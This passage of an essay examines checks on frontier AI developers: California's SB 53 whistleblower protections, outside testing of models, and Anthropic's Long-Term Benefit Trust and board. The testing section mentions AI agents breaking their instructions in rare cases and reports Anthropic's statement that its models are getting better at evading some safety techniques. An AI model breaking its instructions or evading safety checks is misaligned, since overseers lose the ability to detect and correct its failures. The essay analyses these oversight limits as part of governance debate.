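Whistleblower law addresses the problem Kokotajlo faced, which is that the people who know most about a danger can lose the most by speaking about it. California's Senate Bill 53, adopted in 2025, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law itself to the authorities or to a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also give those employees a way to report anonymously.

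A law that protects employees who report dangers makes their complaints weaker evidence of conviction, because an employee who risks nothing has shown less of it than one who gives up her savings. But investigators don't need to know how brave an employee is if she can tell them which test to look at. The law leaves them with slightly less evidence about motives and more about the technology, which is usually an improvement.

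The protection has gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of serious safety incidents, so a salesperson or an ordinary programmer who discovers a problem would have to rely on more general laws. The danger must be catastrophic, which the law defines as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Many worrying events in a laboratory will fall short of that or be hard to connect to it. The law protects reports to officials but not interviews with newspapers, so an employee who thinks the officials are too slow, or too friendly with the company, is still in roughly Kokotajlo's position.

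No law can make someone notice a danger, either. An engineer who believes her company is more careful than others may see an alarming result and sincerely believe it is a bug.

### Testing by outsiders

If no one else tests a model, the company is judging its own product. An outside tester who can run the same model doesn't have to trust the chief executive's motives. Testing works best for claims about what a model does now, such as whether it will help someone make a toxin or stay within its instructions.

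Rare failures are hard to find by testing. Suppose an AI agent breaks its instructions once in every 1,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure. Even an agent that fails only once in 10,000 tasks will fail 1,000 times a day if customers give it ten million tasks a day. These calculations assume that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic says in its filing that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques.

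Evaluators also need the power to act on what they find. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. If so, an evaluator could correctly report a serious danger and the company could still release the model because a competitor was about to release a similar one. Karpf's doubts about who pays the evaluators also apply here, since evaluators who hope for another contract may soften their findings.

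### A board chosen by people without shares

A company's directors can overrule its managers, but shareholders normally elect the directors, and most shareholders want the share price to rise. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to try to avoid this problem. The trust alone holds a special class of share that lets its trustees choose some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would choose one director out of five at first and eventually three. The trust now has the right to choose four out of seven. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

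The trust has had less power than four seats out of seven suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), found in early October that one of the trust's four seats was empty. That left its three directors with three others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario would have decided if the two groups had disagreed.

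Other people may be able to overrule the trust. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, before the share sale, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. Mowshowitz says that under the new arrangements the founders and employees together can overrule it. Outsiders can't check all the details because the trust agreement isn't public.

The trustees also choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. A trustee with no shares may still admire the founders, enjoy the position, or have come to share the company's outlook. Popular AI adds that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it can act mainly by choosing and removing directors. That power could matter in a crisis, but it is a slow way to stop a particular model.

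The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board will also depend on the company's staff to explain what a test result means, because neither of its members is an AI researcher. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan should still know a good deal about testing dangerous products before selling them. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not a safety body.

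The trust has loosened one ordinary check on Anthropic. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules classify Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from needing an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

### Why the insiders' character still matters

Even with good checks, motives can matter if the checks cover only some decisions. Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions a year that affect safety, and that careful staff would get 20 of them wrong while careless staff would get 100 wrong. Outsiders review one decision in ten and correct every mistake they find. The careless company would still have 90 uncorrected mistakes, more than four times as many as a careful company with no outside review. Outsiders would have to review 80% of the careless company's decisions to bring it down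 to the careful company's level.

The example leaves out deterrence. Staff may take more care if they know someone could look. It also assumes that outsiders look at decisions chosen at random, though they might do better to concentrate on the dangerous ones. But nobody outside an AI company sees anything close to 80% of what happens there. For example, an engineer decides whether a strange result is worth another day's work, and a manager decides whether to mention it to the board.

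The checks also depend on people who are willing to disclose problems. A tester can examine a model more thoroughly if the staff say which experiments went badly, and a trustee can ask better questions if somebody has told her what to ask about. A whistleblower has to care enough about a danger to report it.
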